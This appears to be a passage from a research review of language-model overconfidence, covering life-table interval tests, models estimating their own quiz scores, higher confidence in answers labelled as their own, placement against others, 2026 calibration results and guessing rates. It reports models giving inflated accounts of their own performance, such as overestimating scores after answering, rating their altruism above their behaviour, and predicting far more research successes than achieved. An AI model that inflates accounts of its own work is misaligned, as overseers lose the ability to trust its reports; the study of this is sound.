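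The models' guesses were almost as good as possible. The best possible guesses would have been within the margin 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the models averaged 53% to 55%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 48%. The models' average confidence varied much more, from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

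Five of the 11 were reasoning models, and they adjusted their confidence much better than the others. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. For each ten-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points on average among the reasoning models and 7.3 among the others. It rose by ten points for Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence hardly depended on the question.

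The life tables are public, so some reasoning models may have recalled them. The researchers used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from OpenAI's o3, but in less than 1% from the two Claude reasoning models. The Claude models also adjusted their confidence fairly well, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

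The comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself improves calibration, because the models differ in other ways too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and they reflect accuracy as well as calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, so raising the effort from low to standard improved the score, but raising it further did not. Hobor and colleagues cite another study in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident.

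LifeEval is a form of interval evaluation, because the researchers set the width of the interval. People are usually less overprecise in this format than when they produce intervals, so the LifeEval results can't be compared directly with those from FermiEval. The uncertainty in LifeEval is also mostly aleatory, so a model can do well if it has learned how much lifespans vary, whereas the uncertainty in FermiEval is epistemic, so the model has to estimate how limited its own information is.

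Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model's confidence in individual answers can't be used to distinguish overestimation from overprecision. They propose asking the model to estimate its total score on a test and then to say how certain it is of that estimate.

### Estimating a score

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had already tried the first half of this design. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ten at a time, at high-school, college and expert level. In one version, the model answered the ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it read the questions, estimated how many it could answer, and then answered them in response to a separate request.

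The researchers also tried both versions on GPT-4o with two sets of 100 open-ended questions. The next table gives the results as scores out of ten.

| Questions | Actual score | Estimate without answering | Estimate after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set (NaturalQuestions) | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Harder set (SimpleQA) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 7.8 |

After answering, GPT-4o gave the same average estimate for both sets, so it overestimated its score on the harder one by more than four points. When it didn't have to answer first, its estimate for the harder set reflected the greater difficulty and was slightly too low.

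The science questions gave similar results. Xu and colleagues measured the gap between estimated and actual scores with the expected calibration error, which groups estimates by size and averages the gaps without distinguishing overestimates from underestimates.

| Model | Average error after answering (points out of 100) | Average error without answering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.7 | 13.8 |
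| Llama 3 70B | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The paper appears to have swapped the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, so this table recalculates them from the results for each subject. The paper credits GPT-4o with a reduction of about 64%, but that is Claude's figure. GPT-4o's is about 26%.)

Most of the improvement came on hard questions. Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% of the expert physics questions right, but its error of 65 points when it estimated after answering implies that it thought it had got about 90% right. On easy questions, estimating without answering could increase the error. Claude and Llama got about 90% of the college biology questions right, but their errors were both 17 points when they estimated without answering, compared with 8 and 5 points when they estimated after answering. Xu and colleagues say that their method can make models underconfident on easy tasks.

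People usually estimate their scores more accurately after taking a quiz than before it, as Moore and Healy's students did. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie compared people with early chatbots by having 150 people, ChatGPT and Gemini play 20 rounds of Pictionary, a game of guessing what a drawing shows. Both people and chatbots overestimated their scores before playing. Afterwards, the chatbots overestimated their scores even more, while people overestimated theirs slightly less, though that decrease could be due to chance.

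Overestimation may extend beyond tests of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically in 65.6% of their choices. This is weaker evidence than a quiz score, because a model that rates itself at 77.5% on a questionnaire isn't necessarily predicting that it will behave altruistically in 77.5% of its choices.

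### Answers presented as the model's own

After answering, a model may become more confident partly because the answers then appear in the conversation as its own. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, inserted an answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in the answer in three ways.

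| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open-weight models | Extra confidence in "own" answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to the word "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The answers were the same in both conditions, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the "own" answers included ones the models would not have chosen, and the models were surer of those too. Part of the gap could come from the wording, since at least one version of the question changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

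Models were less overconfident when an answer was presented as the user's, but they were still overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 135% to 243% for the user's answers, depending on the measure, and from 198% to 315% for the model's own.

This effect may have raised confidence in Michael and colleagues' HaluEval test, because the prompt told the models that they had written the supplied answers. Hansson and colleagues found something similar in people, but they had different students produce and judge the intervals, whereas the effect in models appeared when the same model judged the same answer under two labels.

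The experiment could be extended to test overplacement. Suppose a model and a user give identical answers to ten questions, so their scores are equal. If the model is 18 percentage points more confident in each answer when it is presented as the model's own rather than the user's, its confidence ratings would imply that it beat the user by 1.8 questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't ask models to compare scores, so we don't know whether the models would claim this lead.

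### What "others" means for a model

Xu and colleagues tested placement by asking each model how many of ten questions "A" could answer. They described A as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. They got a score for A by telling the same model to play that role and answer the questions.

Xu and colleagues' formula subtracts the model's error about itself from its error about A. Moore and Healy subtract in the opposite order. By their definition, all three models underplaced themselves against experts, which Xu and colleagues call "overplacement", and overplaced themselves against laymen. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also overplaced themselves against a random person, while Claude 3 was close to calibrated. Xu and colleagues show the size of these errors only in charts.

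These results treat a model's score when it answers as another person as that person's actual score, which is doubtful. Suppose a model gets 6 out of 10 in physics, thinks it got 7, and estimates that a layman would get 3. When told to answer as a layman, it still gets about 6, because the role hardly changes its accuracy. By Moore and Healy's formula, it has overplaced itself by (7 − 3) − (6 − 6), or four points. But if real laymen would get 3, the correct figure is (7 − 3) − (6 − 3), or one point, all of which comes from overestimating its own score. The experiment therefore shows that models don't lower their performance to fit a role, but it is weak evidence about whether they misjudge other people.

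Xu and colleagues found that assigning models a role with a race, gender and age also changed the models' confidence in their own answers. Claude 3 and Llama 3 became underconfident in every role and were less confident as women than as men, though their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o showed much smaller differences. Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about race, reporting in one place that models were more confident in an Asian role and in another that most became underconfident in it.

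A better test would use the actual scores of other test takers on the same questions, whether people, other models, or separate runs of the same model. Each would test something different. A model asked to compare itself with people needs to know how people do on such questions, while a model asked about another run of itself should not expect to score higher.

Moore and Healy's explanation of misplacement may not apply to models either. It assumes that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted their own behaviour. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted its later behaviour better than the model itself did (a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19). Models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

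Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models several kinds of question about themselves, including how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. They compared the replies with simple rules, such as always predicting the model's average accuracy. Overall, the models did slightly better than these rules. Training improved their predictions, though apparently not by giving them special access to how they reach their answers. If a model has no better information about itself than about others, Moore and Healy's theory gives no reason to expect it to overplace itself on easy tasks and underplace itself on hard ones.

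### Results from the second half of 2026

Not all of the more recent models are overconfident. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Those two models each had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had one minute per question and internet access (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

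Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 83% right. Among the answers in which Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% and got 94.8% right. When irrelevant documents were added, its average confidence on such answers was 93.5% and its accuracy was 88.9%, making it slightly overconfident. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the study probably exaggerates overconfidence somewhat.

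A model made a much larger error when it predicted its success on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable ones. The model's stated chances for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes, but it settled only nine in about three weeks of attempts.

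This is overestimation, but the way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates it. If its ratings contain random errors, the conjectures it rates above 50% will include many that it has overrated by chance. Its ratings might be less inflated on problems that someone else chose. They still had some predictive value, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. With nine successes in total, the size of this difference is uncertain.

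Nobody appears to have published LifeEval or placement results for the models released in November 2026.

### Guessing when it doesn't know

There are current figures on how often models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate":

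Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how readily a model answers and doesn't involve its stated confidence. Suppose two models have identical, perfectly calibrated beliefs about 100 questions. Each is 90% sure of its answer to 50 of them and 20% sure of its answer to the rest. If one model answers everything, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong, and its rate is 100%. If the other answers only the 50 questions it is 90% sure of, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, so its rate is 5 ÷ 55, or 9%. Neither is overconfident. They differ only in how sure they must be before answering, and the best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

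A low rate doesn't rule out overprecision either, because a model that declines most questions can still be far too sure of the few it answers. Researchers need the model's stated confidence to measure overprecision. Scale Labs uses stated confidence to calculate calibration errors for its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions. The test on financial documents required an answer to every question, and no model declined. Claude Fable 5 would therefore have had a rate of 100% by Artificial Analysis's formula, even though its stated confidence was close to its accuracy.
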